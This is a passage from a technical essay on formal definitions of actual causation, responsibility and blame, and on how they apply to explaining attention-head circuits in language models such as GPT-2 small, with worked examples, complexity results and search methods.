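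Chockler and Halpern also consider ruling out the setting in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. Suzy's degree of responsibility then falls to 1/2, because we have to stop Billy's throw instead. Under the modified version, the same restriction would make Suzy's throw only part of a joint cause with Billy's, and Billy would get a degree of 1/2 even though his rock never touched the bottle.

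### Blame

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) points out that the degree of responsibility assumes we know all the relevant facts and how the world works. The *degree of blame* is the expected degree of responsibility for someone who lacks some of this knowledge. To calculate it, we work out the degree of responsibility in each situation the person considered possible before acting, then average the results, weighted by the probability of each situation.

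Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman is equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

In another example, Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely when she throws. Her responsibility is 0 if the bottle is already broken, 1/2 if her rock and Billy's hit together, and 1 if her rock hits first or if Billy doesn't throw. Her degree of blame is the average, (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8.

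The degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use. A doctor who didn't know about a drug's side effects may have no blame relative to what they believed, but a lot relative to what they should have known.

Someone can also be to blame for an outcome without being a cause of it. In Halpern's example of the two companies that polluted the river, when 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, the smaller polluter isn't a cause under the modified version, but it can still have some blame. Suppose the smaller polluter thought the other company was equally likely to dump 0, 50 or 100 kilograms. Its own 60 kilograms would be decisive only if the other company dumped 50, so its degree of blame is 1/3.

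A researcher can take the same kind of average over prompts for an attention head, even though the head has no beliefs. If a head's degree of responsibility is 1 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, its expected degree of responsibility is 1/10. This is a type-level measure, like an average patching score.

### Shapley values for two heads

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, are the best-known way to divide credit so that the shares add up to a fixed total. To calculate them, we start with every component switched off, switch them on one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

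Two heads can be added in only two orders. Suppose the model predicts "Mary" when both heads are present and not when both are absent. In each order, the head that changes the prediction to "Mary" when added gets all the credit.

| Circuit | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both heads are needed | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
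| Primary head with a dormant backup | Primary 1, backup 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

If either head is enough, the first one added gets the credit, and if both are needed, the second one does. Each head gets the credit in one of the two orders, so the values are the same in both circuits.

When the backup is added before the primary, the primary's absence switches it on, and the model predicts "Mary". The backup therefore gets half the credit, even though it did nothing in the actual run.

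This result assumes that a head that is present can respond to the others. If we instead add each head at its recorded value, the backup's value is always 0, so it gets no credit and the primary's Shapley value is 1. A dormant backup's credit comes from runs in which it behaves differently than it did in the actual run, not from averaging over orders.

In other cases, Shapley values distinguish between causes that have the same degree of responsibility. In the fish doorbell example, the lock stays shut if the electricity fails or if both the public and the operator fail to act. If all three failures occur, each belongs to a joint cause with two members, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the electricity failure and 1/6 for each of the others, because only the electricity failure is enough by itself to keep the lock shut.

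Chockler and Halpern raise a similar problem with elections. The only voter in a 1–0 election and each of the winner's voters in a 100–99 election all have a degree of responsibility of 1, though responsibility seems more diffuse in the larger election. If we divide the credit among the winner's supporters using Shapley values, the only voter in the first election gets 1 and each of the winner's 100 voters in the second gets 1/100.

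### Should the shares add up to one?

Shares have to add up to the whole when they divide something limited, such as a bill. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and either would have broken it, charging each of them $50 seems fair. But if it took both rocks to break the bottle, a share of 1/2 doesn't show that each child could have saved it by not throwing.

Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American tort law that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another was also a cause. Under joint and several liability, the bottle's owner could recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money. They also note that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible even if Suzy's rock hit first, although his degree of responsibility is 0 under their definition.

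Explaining a single model output does not usually require dividing a total among its causes. When two heads are both needed for a prediction, removing either one stops the prediction altogether, but a reader told that each has a share of 1/2 may expect removing one to remove only half the effect. An explanation is more informative if it reports which sets of components are causes and which witness sets they need, and treats any shares as a summary.

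### The bank that checks only men

The most common use of Shapley values in machine learning is *SHAP*, which divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. Each feature's share is the change in the prediction when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features can be added. When a feature hasn't been added yet, SHAP averages over the values it might have.

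In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues test SHAP on an imaginary bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it, so the natural explanation is her gender.

Neither Alice's gender nor her bad credit passes the but-for test. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her for that. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her for being a woman. But she never actually failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause. No witness set makes her credit a cause.

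To apply SHAP, Urbaniak and colleagues make the bank less consistent. It now checks 20% of women and 90% of men and still rejects anyone it doesn't check. It approves 90% of women and all men who pass, and 5% of men who fail. These are the resulting chances of approval:

| | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0% | 18% |
| Man | 4.5% | 90% |

If half the applicants are women and half of each group has bad credit, the average chance is 28.1%. Alice's is 0%, so SHAP divides a difference of 28.1 percentage points.

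If we add gender first, the chance drops to 9%, the average for women, and adding bad credit takes it to 0%. If we add credit first, it drops to 2.25%, and adding gender takes it to 0%. Averaged over the two orders, gender accounts for 10.7 points of the drop and credit for 17.4. SHAP therefore gives more weight to credit than to gender, even though the bank probably never looked at the credit record.

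The arithmetic reasonably explains why someone like Alice has a low chance of approval, but it doesn't use the fact that nobody checked her credit. The same problem arises for Bob, a man with bad credit who failed the check. His gender also gets 10.7 points, but in favor of approval, although gender played a very different part in his case.

Adding the check result as a third feature doesn't solve this. Standard SHAP then needs the approval rate for people with good credit who failed the check, and under the bank's rules no such people exist. Causal SHAP, a variant that accounts for how features affect one another, gives no answer for Bob. It avoids the problem for Alice but still ranks credit above gender, by 17.6 points to 9.7.

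SHAP values also sum to 0 when a prediction equals the average prediction. Every feature can then get a value of 0, even if changing one of them would have changed the output.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Judea Pearl defined three probabilities that seem closer to what we want:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened.
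- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither happened.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the chance that the outcome would happen with the cause and not without it.

For Alice's gender, the probability of necessity is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, the chance that the bank would have checked a man with bad credit and approved him anyway. For her credit, it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Both are sufficient with probability 1, so this approach also ranks credit first. Changing Alice's gender triggers a credit check, and these definitions don't let us hold its result fixed.

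For a network with the prompt, random seed and alternative value all fixed, the probability of necessity is 1 for a but-for cause and 0 for anything else.

### Averaging over witness sets

Urbaniak and colleagues combine these probabilities with witness sets in a score they call *probabilistic causal impact*, or PCI. Halpern's definition requires *some* witness set to work. PCI measures how often a randomly chosen one does:

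1. Draw values for any random factors in the model.
2. Draw a set of variables to change and a set of witnesses to hold fixed.
3. Run the model with the first set at its actual values, then again with alternative values, holding the witnesses fixed both times.
4. Count a success for each changed variable if the outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second.

In the simplest form, a variable's score is the proportion of all draws that count as successes for it. With one variable to change, two possible values and no witnesses, this score equals the probability of necessity and sufficiency.

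For Alice at the less consistent bank, the published scores without witnesses are 0.210 for gender and 0.240 for credit. Allowing the check result as a witness puts gender ahead, with 0.263 against 0.199 for credit. Those two scores are products of separate averages for necessity and sufficiency. Applying the definition as written gives 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit.

The argument for averaging is that some witness sets are more ordinary than others. In an example from Urbaniak and colleagues, one person drops a lit match beside a fuel pump. Another drops one 200 feet away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which then runs to the gas station. Both matches cause a fire, but the second does so only by a fluke. An average can give less weight to such flukes, whereas Halpern's definition treats both cases the same.

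### When a positive score means a cause

Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score of an actual cause is always positive. Every allowed pairing of changed variables and witnesses, and every alternative value, must have some chance of being drawn. No variable that we may change can be fully determined by the others. In the toy network, we therefore can't list both P and B as candidates, because B depends only on P, but we can still use B as a witness. Continuous variables need further conditions.

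They say that the converse also holds under suitable conditions, so a positive score identifies an actual cause. The original bank shows why those conditions matter. It has no randomness, so we can list every draw. The table shows what happens to Alice's application.

| Changed | Nothing held fixed | "Did not fail a check" held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Rejected | Approved |
| Credit | Rejected | Rejected |
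| Gender and credit | Approved | Approved |

If the six draws are equally likely, gender scores 3/6, because three of them change gender and lead to approval. Credit scores 2/6, from two draws that also change gender. But credit isn't part of any cause here, since gender is a cause by itself and AC3 therefore rules out the pair.

Urbaniak and colleagues want credit to have a positive score at the less consistent bank because that bank sometimes checks women's credit, so Alice's might have mattered. That reason doesn't apply when the bank never checks women's credit. If we draw only one variable to change at a time, credit's score falls to 0 and gender's is 1/4. But that method would miss joint causes, so for a single output it is safer to check minimality separately than to treat every variable with a positive score as a cause.

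The scores also depend on how we make the draws. If we draw one variable more often than another, its score can be higher for that reason alone. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend dividing each score by how often its variable is included before comparing them.

An average can also hide a rare witness set. Suppose there are ten possible witnesses and only one of their 1,024 combinations reveals that the outcome depends on the candidate. Under Halpern's definition, that one combination is enough to make the candidate a cause. But if all combinations are equally likely, 1,000 draws will miss it about 38% of the time. Even if we find it, the score will be around 0.001, which is easy to mistake for zero.

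This is less of a problem when adding witnesses to a successful set doesn't make it fail, as in one of Urbaniak and colleagues' benchmarks. We can then concentrate the search on small sets. But we can't generally know in advance how many draws will be enough, and a score of 0 from a limited sample doesn't rule a cause out.

### An account based on information

*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) objects to the way philosophers and computer scientists usually develop definitions of actual causation. Someone proposes a definition that fits the known examples, someone else finds a counterexample, and the definition is changed. We have little reason to trust a definition developed this way when we apply it to a neural network, where we have few intuitions to test it against. One of the paper's examples is the Go-playing program AlphaGo. We can record all of its internal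 values and still not know which part of the board caused a move.

This account instead starts from general principles adapted from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. A cause must make a difference to the probabilities. A set of elements can be a cause if it has an effect beyond those its parts have separately, and the account selects the set for which this additional effect is strongest. The account is designed for networks of discrete elements, such as logic gates, that update in steps.

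Albantakis and colleagues differ from Halpern and Pearl mainly in considering all the alternative states at once, with equal weight, instead of looking for one contingency under which the effect depends on the cause. For example, a gate with two inputs, A and B, has four possible input states, which are equally likely to begin with. If both inputs are on, we can calculate how much more likely that state becomes once we know that the gate is on, and express the increase in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old.

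| Gate | A was on | Both were on |
|---|---|---|
| "Or" | From 1/2 to 2/3 (0.415 bits) | From 1/4 to 1/3 (0.415 bits) |
| "And" | From 1/2 to 1 (1 bit) | From 1/4 to 1 (2 bits) |

For the "or" gate, the pair scores no higher than one input alone, so the cause is a single input. The inputs are symmetrical, so nothing determines which one. For the "and" gate, the pair scores higher than either input alone, so the cause is the pair.

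The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives the opposite answers, as it did for the two forest fires. The pair of inputs is the cause for the "or" gate, and each input is a separate cause for the "and" gate. Halpern's test is about what would have prevented the outcome, while this calculation is about which earlier state the outcome indicates. Halpern's answers are more useful to someone who wants to know what to change to get a different output.

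Albantakis and colleagues' account would also be hard to apply to a transformer. It weights possible states equally, but a head's output has too many possible values to list, and most of them would never occur on a real prompt. The account covers only direct causes, from one step to the next. It could be extended to several steps by using the overall probabilities from the first to the last, but Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that this would ignore the actual states in between, which we hold fixed to distinguish a primary head from its backup.

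## Searching for causes among many components

The tests so far required knowing in advance which components to change and which to hold fixed. Without that knowledge, the number of combinations to test grows as it did for input features. Each component can be changed, held fixed or left free, so n components with one alternative value each give about 3<sup>n</sup> combinations.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 3<sup>144</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>68</sup>, combinations. If each head counts as a separate variable at each of the Mary prompt's 14 token positions, the number of combinations has 962 digits. With one variable per head and five alternative values for each, there are 7<sup>144</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>121</sup>, combinations.

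Testing whether one particular head is a cause by itself takes far fewer runs, because only later heads are worth holding fixed. The table is based on one alternative value, heads as the only variables, and a computer that does a thousand runs per second. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Layer of the head | Later heads | Witness sets to try | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 1 | Instant |
| 10 | 12 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
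| 9 | 24 | 17 million | 5 hours |
| 8 | 36 | 69 billion | 2 years |
| 0 | 132 | 5 × 10<sup>39</sup> | 10<sup>29</sup> years |

Checking exactly whether name mover 10.0 is a cause would therefore take seconds, and checking 9.6 or 9.9 would take an afternoon. Exact checks are infeasible for heads in the first nine layers. They are also infeasible for most joint causes, since there are 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, each with its own witness sets.

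### Why there is no general shortcut

A cleverer method might avoid trying every combination, but Halpern proved that no method can be fast on every model unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single event is a cause is *NP-complete*. This means a proposed witness is quick to check by running the model once, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

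The proof uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub> makes a logical formula F true. We can turn any such problem into a question about causes:

- Add a master switch S, which the context sets to 0.
- Let every X<sub>i</sub> copy S.
- Let Y = S ∧ F.

Every variable, including Y, is 0 in the actual case. To test whether S = 0 is a cause of Y = 0, we set S to 1, which also sets every X<sub>i</sub> to 1 except those we hold at their actual value of 0. Choosing a witness set therefore means choosing which variables in F are true, and Y becomes 1 only if that choice makes F true. So S = 0 is a cause exactly when some choice satisfies F.

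For example, let F be "exactly one of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> is true". Turning on S alone makes both true, so F is false and Y stays at 0. If we also hold X<sub>2</sub> at 0, F becomes true and Y becomes 1. An algorithm that found causes quickly could therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

For sets of events, the problem is *D<sub>1</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete* because it combines two questions. AC2 requires a witness for the set, and AC3 requires that no smaller subset has one. Similarly, to confirm that the shortest delivery route is exactly 100 miles long, we have to find a 100-mile route and rule out every shorter one.

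Deciding causation is even harder under the earlier definitions. The problem is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete under the original definition and D<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete under the updated one. Even with a proposed contingency, we have to check the sufficiency clause for every subset of the other variables, so verifying the contingency also requires a search.

These results concern the worst case. They imply that a method that works well on some prompts may fail on others, but not that the causes of an ordinary prediction are hard to find.

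### What logic solvers can do

Although satisfiability is hard in the worst case, modern SAT solvers often handle formulas with thousands of variables. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, used one to search for witnesses. Their formula for a candidate cause requires four things:

- The outcome does not occur.
- The context is unchanged.
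- Every variable in the candidate has the opposite of its actual value.
- Every other variable either follows its equation or has its actual value.

The last requirement covers all the witness sets at once. For Suzy's throw, the solver finds the case where she doesn't throw, Billy does, neither rock hits, and the bottle survives. In this case, "Billy's rock hits" is 0 although its equation would make it 1, so it must be in the witness set.

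Ibrahim and colleagues checked candidate causes in models of more than 4,000 variables in under five seconds, whereas earlier searches had handled fewer than 30 variables. Checking minimality was harder because they had to list every solution of a second formula, which could exhaust the computer's memory.

Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, avoided the list by having the solver find the solution that changes the fewest variables in the candidate. Both of their new methods solved all 224 test questions about large models, most in seconds and the hardest in under two minutes, while the older method solved only 187.

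They also used integer programming, which optimizes a quantity under linear constraints, to find a cause without being given a candidate. The method answered 63 of 67 questions. It took 63 seconds on a model with about 8,200 variables and 1,400 seconds on a more complex model with 6,600, and it ran out of memory on a third with 7,150.

The integer program returns only one cause, chosen to minimize the combined size of the cause and its witness set. For the broken bottle, it returns the impact of Suzy's rock but not her throw. Finding all the causes would require solving the program repeatedly, each time excluding the causes already found.

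These solvers need yes-or-no variables and equations written as logical formulas. Many of their large test models were trees or descriptions of how an insider might steal a master key. An attention head's equation involves thousands of multiplications and an exponential function. Translating even GPT-2 small into logic would produce an enormous formula, so the 8,000-variable results are little evidence of whether a solver could handle 144 heads.

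Strobel and colleagues' branch-and-bound search works with a real network, but its variables are input features. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* lists every cause in any finite causal model without loops. Its method works backward from the outcome to find the combinations of values that would prevent it, then looks up each candidate cause and witness set instead of trying alternative values one by one. This still takes up to about 3<sup>a</sup> lookups, where a is the number of variables that can affect the outcome, and the paper's experiments stop at 15 variables. In a transformer, nearly every component can affect the output through the residual stream, so a would be close to the total number of components.

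### Searching with forward passes

We can avoid translating the network by treating it as a black box that we can run with interventions. *Searching for Actual Causes* does this with a *beam search*, which builds up combinations and keeps only the most promising ones:

1. Change each component by itself and record any change that prevents the outcome.
2. Of the other changes, keep the b that came closest to preventing it.
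3. Extend each of these by one more component, either changed or held at its actual value, and run the model again.
4. Record new causes, discard any set that contains a smaller one, and repeat from step 2.

The method needs a measure of how close a run came to preventing the outcome. Such a measure can be difficult to design in other fields, but for a language model an obvious choice is the lead of "Mary" over the next most likely word. With 144 heads, one alternative value and b = 100, each round after the first takes at most 28,600 runs. Ten rounds would take about five minutes at a thousand runs per second.

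This search can miss a cause that has a good backup. In the toy network with primary head P and backup B, lowering P to 1 prevents the prediction only if we hold B at 0. Otherwise the lead stays at 2, so changing P alone comes no closer to preventing the outcome than doing nothing. A search with a narrow beam could easily drop P before testing it with B held at 0.

If the search misses P as a cause by itself, it could also later find a pair that includes P and wrongly report that pair as a joint cause. A reported set is therefore minimal only relative to the combinations the search tried.

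The same work gives a second algorithm that starts with the variables directly feeding the outcome and traces causes backward. Its exact version provably finds every cause, and it is efficient when each variable has few direct inputs. But all 144 heads feed GPT-2's output directly through the residual stream, so an exhaustive first step alone would involve 2<sup>144</sup> combinations.

### Averaging over witness sets in a language model

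Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, brought witness sets into experiments on attention heads. They average over many witness sets, as probabilistic causal impact does, rather than looking for one that works.

Each draw divides the model's components into three groups. The heads in M take their values from a counterfactual prompt x′. The heads in W, all of which come after some head in M, keep their values from the original prompt x. Everything else recomputes. If m′ and w are the values of the two groups and Y is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one, then

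Effect = Y(x) − Y(x, m′, w)

For one prompt and one draw, this is the AC2 test with a number as the result instead of a yes or no. The *witness-integrated effect* is the average of this number over many draws of M and W. The published scores also average over pairs of prompts.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this reversed the order of the two groups of name movers:

| | Primary name movers | Backup name movers |
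|---|---|---|
| No witnesses | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Averaged over witness sets | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Without witnesses, the backup heads appear to matter about five times as much as the primary heads they back up. Holding later heads at their original values as witnesses stops them from compensating, and the primary heads then appear to matter more than the backups. This is good evidence that ordinary patching can rank components in the wrong order for someone who wants to know what produced the output.

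An average effect doesn't show that the primaries caused a particular prediction. A drop of 1.16 from the average lead of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured would still leave "Mary" ahead by 2.40.

### Learning which heads to patch

Sampling enough sets to score every head this way would be too slow in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a program called JuntaLearner to choose the sets:

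1. Give each head an adjustable number that controls how likely the program is to select it.
2. Draw several sets of heads, and optionally a witness set for each.
3. Patch each set on a batch of prompt pairs and measure the drop in the lead.
4. Adjust the numbers to favor heads in the sets that caused larger drops.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets.
6. Rank the heads by the adjustments recorded during training.

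For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the standard run starts with sets of 142 heads and ends with sets of seven. Large sets can include both a primary head and its backup, and patching the two together shows an effect that patching either alone would not. Smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues judged the rankings by three scores. *Faithfulness* is how much of the task performance remains after patching every head outside the top-ranked group. *Kill* is how much is lost after patching the group itself. *Net* is kill minus the average damage that patching the same group does to other tasks. Each score is an average over groups of different sizes, weighted toward small groups.

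The tests covered five tasks on each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These are the average scores:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

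With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than exact patching of single heads. The top row looks better partly because the researchers chose its settings based on their scores. The rival method Matryoshka Attribution trains by patching everything *outside* the selected group. It nearly matches the others on faithfulness but is well behind on the other two scores, which suggests that the heads that can support a behavior aren't always the ones whose removal stops it.

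JuntaLearner's main practical advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes to train on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. Exact patching needs a run for every head on every prompt pair, whereas JuntaLearner's training budget doesn't grow with the number of heads. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

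### When holding witnesses made the scores worse

Witness sets did not generally improve these rankings. Holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the net score but lowered the kill and faithfulness scores. The standard setting for all three models holds nothing fixed.

One reason is that patching a large set of components partly replaces holding others fixed. If the set includes both a primary head and its backup, the backup can't compensate, so there is less need to hold it fixed.

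The scores also favor rankings made without witnesses, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues let all the unpatched heads respond when they measured kill and faithfulness. Kill measures what we must remove to stop a behavior, and for that purpose a backup head matters as much as a primary one. A ranking that correctly put dormant backups last could therefore get a lower kill score. The mixed result is a reason not to rely on witnesses to disable a behavior, but weak evidence about how well they help explain an output.

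Net raises a different problem because it penalizes heads that many tasks rely on. A head can be a but-for cause of "Mary" while also being needed for addition and grammar. Such a head is still a cause, even if someone might reasonably leave it out of an explanation because it is uninformative.

All these scores are averages over many prompt pairs, so they support only type-level claims. A JuntaLearner ranking can suggest which heads to test on the Mary prompt, but those heads still have to be tested on that prompt.

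### Starting from a disabled network

*A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* proposes a search that disables everything but the candidate and then restores components. This search can mistake a backup for a cause, because the disabled components usually have values they didn't have in the actual run. The modified definition forbids such values unless the components are part of the candidate cause. In the toy network, disabling P switches B on, and removing B then changes the prediction. But B's value was 0 in the actual run, so removing it only returns it to that value.

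We can repair the search by counting every changed component as part of the candidate:

1. Change all the components and check that the outcome no longer occurs.
2. Return one component to its recorded value.
3. If the outcome is still absent, leave that component there. Otherwise, change it back.
4. Continue until every component has had a turn.

The components still changed at the end satisfy AC2, with all the others as the witness set, so they are a cause or contain one. For 144 heads, the search takes only 145 runs.

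The result can depend on the order in which the search tries the components. In the fish doorbell example, where the electricity, the public and the operator all fail, the search finds the electricity together with either the operator or the public, depending on which of the two it tries first.

A more serious problem is that the search holds every restored component fixed, so it tends to miss causes that work through other components. Suppose we start the bottle example by setting all four of the throws and hits to 0. Restoring the impact of Suzy's rock always shatters the bottle, so removing that impact is the only change left at the end. The search can never pick out her throw, because changing the throw affects the bottle only if the impact can change with it. In a transformer, the search would favor heads near the output over the earlier heads that supplied their information.

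The first step can fail too. If the alternative value for "Billy's rock hits" is 1, changing everything makes his rock hit, so the bottle still shatters. Something similar can happen in GPT-2 small, where patching all 144 heads usually lowered the correct name's lead less than patching 26 of them did.

### A feasible search on one prompt

No published tool seems to run the full Halpern-Pearl test on the internal components of a language model for one forward pass, and the script that *A11* proposes has not been written yet. The closest tool is probably *actualcauses*, the Python module released with *Searching for Actual Causes*. It accepts any model that we can intervene on and rerun, if each variable has a limited list of possible values. Its published experiments use small causal models and a family of models about stealing a master key.

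A researcher could still run a limited version of the test on GPT-2 small. Suppose they have chosen the Mary prompt, the outcome event "the model predicted Mary", heads as the variables, and one alternative value for each head from a counterfactual prompt. A reasonable search would be:

1. *Test every head alone.* Change each head twice, first with all later heads free and then with all of them held at their recorded values. This takes 288 runs.
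2. *Hold random groups.* For each head, repeat the test 20 times, holding a different random half of the later heads each time. This takes up to 2,880 more runs.
3. *Make a shortlist.* Keep about 12 heads, including those with the largest drop in *any* run and any likely backups, which conditional co-ablation can suggest.
4. *Test the shortlist thoroughly.* Try every way of changing, holding or freeing the 12 heads, starting with the fewest changes. Do this once with all other heads free and once with them all held.
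5. *Challenge the result.* Look for smaller causes inside each joint cause by trying more witness sets from outside the shortlist. Then check whether the successful runs pushed later neurons outside their normal range.

The fourth step takes about 1.1 million runs, or 18 minutes at a thousand runs per second. Each extra head on the shortlist triples that, so 15 heads would take about eight hours.

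The second step uses random groups to handle cases like Suzy's throw. If we remove her throw, Billy's rock hits when every later variable is free to respond, and Suzy's own rock still hits when we hold them all. Her throw makes a difference only when we hold Billy's rock and leave hers free. If each later variable has an even chance of being held, that happens in a quarter of draws, and 20 draws would miss it only about 0.3% of the time. Averaging would dilute one successful draw with 19 failures, so we take the largest drop instead. The chance of success falls quickly if a draw must hold several particular heads and leave several others free.

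One witness is enough to show that a single head is a cause, but failing to find one doesn't rule the head out. Claims about joint causes are less secure. If changing two heads together prevents the prediction, they are a joint cause only if neither is a cause by itself, and an untested witness set might show that one of them is.

A report should therefore say which combinations the search left out. For example, a researcher might write that head 9.9 was a cause of "the model predicted Mary" with head 10.7 held at its recorded value, that heads 9.6 and 10.0 were jointly a cause within the limits of the search, and that the search covered every combination of 12 named heads. They should add that the search treated the other 132 heads only as a block, except in the individual tests, the random groups and the extra minimality checks, and never held an MLP layer fixed.

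## When the verdict looks wrong: disputed cases and other definitions

A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is already there and he wants to make the bodyguard look good. The man drinks the coffee and survives. The story comes from Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*. Halpern accepts that the antidote is a cause of the man's survival under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

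If we remove the antidote, the assassin adds no poison and the man lives, so the antidote fails the but-for test. But if we remove the antidote and hold the poison at its actual value, the man dies, so the antidote satisfies AC2 with the poison in the witness set. Halpern grants that this is counterintuitive, because the antidote only neutralized poison that would not have been there without it.

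### One circuit, two descriptions

A network could do the same thing. Suppose head A outputs 1 on some prompt and triggers a later head S, whose output is −A. The lead of "Mary" is

Y = A + S + 0.5

and the model predicts "Mary" if Y is above 0.

| Run | A | S | Y | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | Mary |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Mary |
| Set A to 0, hold S at −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | not Mary |

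A is a cause of the prediction although its net effect on the lead is zero. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does something similar when it lowers the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, though it cancels only part of what they add.

Now let S′ = S + 1. If we substitute S′ − 1 for S, the equations become

S′ = 1 − A and Y = A + S′ − 0.5

In the actual run, S′ is 0. When we remove A, S′ rises to 1 and keeps "Mary" ahead. A is then a primary head and S′ its dormant backup, like Suzy's rock and Billy's, where it seemed right to call the primary a cause. But the network hasn't changed, because we have only moved a constant from one term to another.

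We can do the same with the coffee story. If we replace the variable "poisoned" with "free of poison", poison-free coffee becomes a backup that would have kept the man alive without the antidote.

In a real transformer such as GPT-2, we can shift an attention head's output by a constant without changing the network's output on any prompt. The weights that the head gives to different positions always add up to 1, so adding a constant to everything it collects adds a constant to its output. We can then subtract that constant from the layer's bias. Zero is therefore not a special value for a head's output in the equations.

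Halpern had reached the general conclusion in 2008 from a simpler story. The assassin has a change of heart and adds no poison, but the bodyguard adds the antidote anyway. The man survives if there is an antidote or no poison. This is the same equation as in the "or" fire, so a definition that uses only the equations must treat both stories alike. But people readily call the lightning and the match causes of the fire, and they don't call the needless antidote a cause of the survival.

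Under the modified version, the needless antidote and the absence of poison are jointly a cause, which Halpern finds fairly reasonable. Joint causes of this kind could be extremely common in a network. Many inactive components could have overturned the prediction if they had been active and some other component hadn't counteracted them. Each such pair would be a joint cause if changing either component alone wasn't enough to overturn the prediction.

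In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train took, the flip isn't a cause of the arrival. If "took the left track" and "took the right track" are separate variables, we can hold the left-track variable at 0, and the flip becomes a cause. Similarly, suppose one head selects which of two equally good later heads copies the name. The selecting head would count as a cause if each later head had its own variable, but not if a single variable recorded which one did the copying.

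### Discounting abnormal witnesses

Hall (2007) argues in *Structural Equations and Causation* that accounts based on structural equations fail because they don't distinguish a system's default states from deviations. Halpern's remedy keeps the equations and adds a ranking of *worlds*, which are complete assignments of values to the variables. Worlds of rank 0 are reasonably likely, and worlds of higher rank are less likely. A witness counts only if it fits some world whose rank is no higher than the actual world's.

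The motivation comes from psychology. When people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change something exceptional about the case. If someone leaves work at the usual time and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic, we blame the traffic, even though leaving earlier would also have helped.

Halpern first considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than the actual world, but this was too strong. If all ways of voting in a 6–5 election are equally normal, none of the winner's voters would be a cause of the victory.

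Normality is most useful when the candidate causes are things that didn't happen. Suppose Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors, and the one assigned to him forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him too, so all 100 omissions pass the but-for test. Halpern gives rank 1 to a world where the assigned doctor treats Billy, rank 2 to the actual world, and rank 3 to a world where an unassigned doctor treats him. With this ranking, only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause of Billy's staying sick.

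Silent components in a network raise the same difficulty. For almost any prediction, there are probably many components that could have changed it by becoming active. We want to name only those that usually become active on similar prompts, and a ranking could express this.

For the assassin who poisons only coffee that already contains an antidote, the witness is a world with poison and no antidote. That world contradicts the story, so it is less normal than what happened, and the antidote is no longer a cause. But this result depends on how we rank worlds. If we count unusual acts, coffee with nothing added has rank 0, coffee with only poison or only antidote has rank 1, and coffee with both has rank 2. The witness then has a lower rank than the actual world, so it is more normal and the antidote is a cause again.

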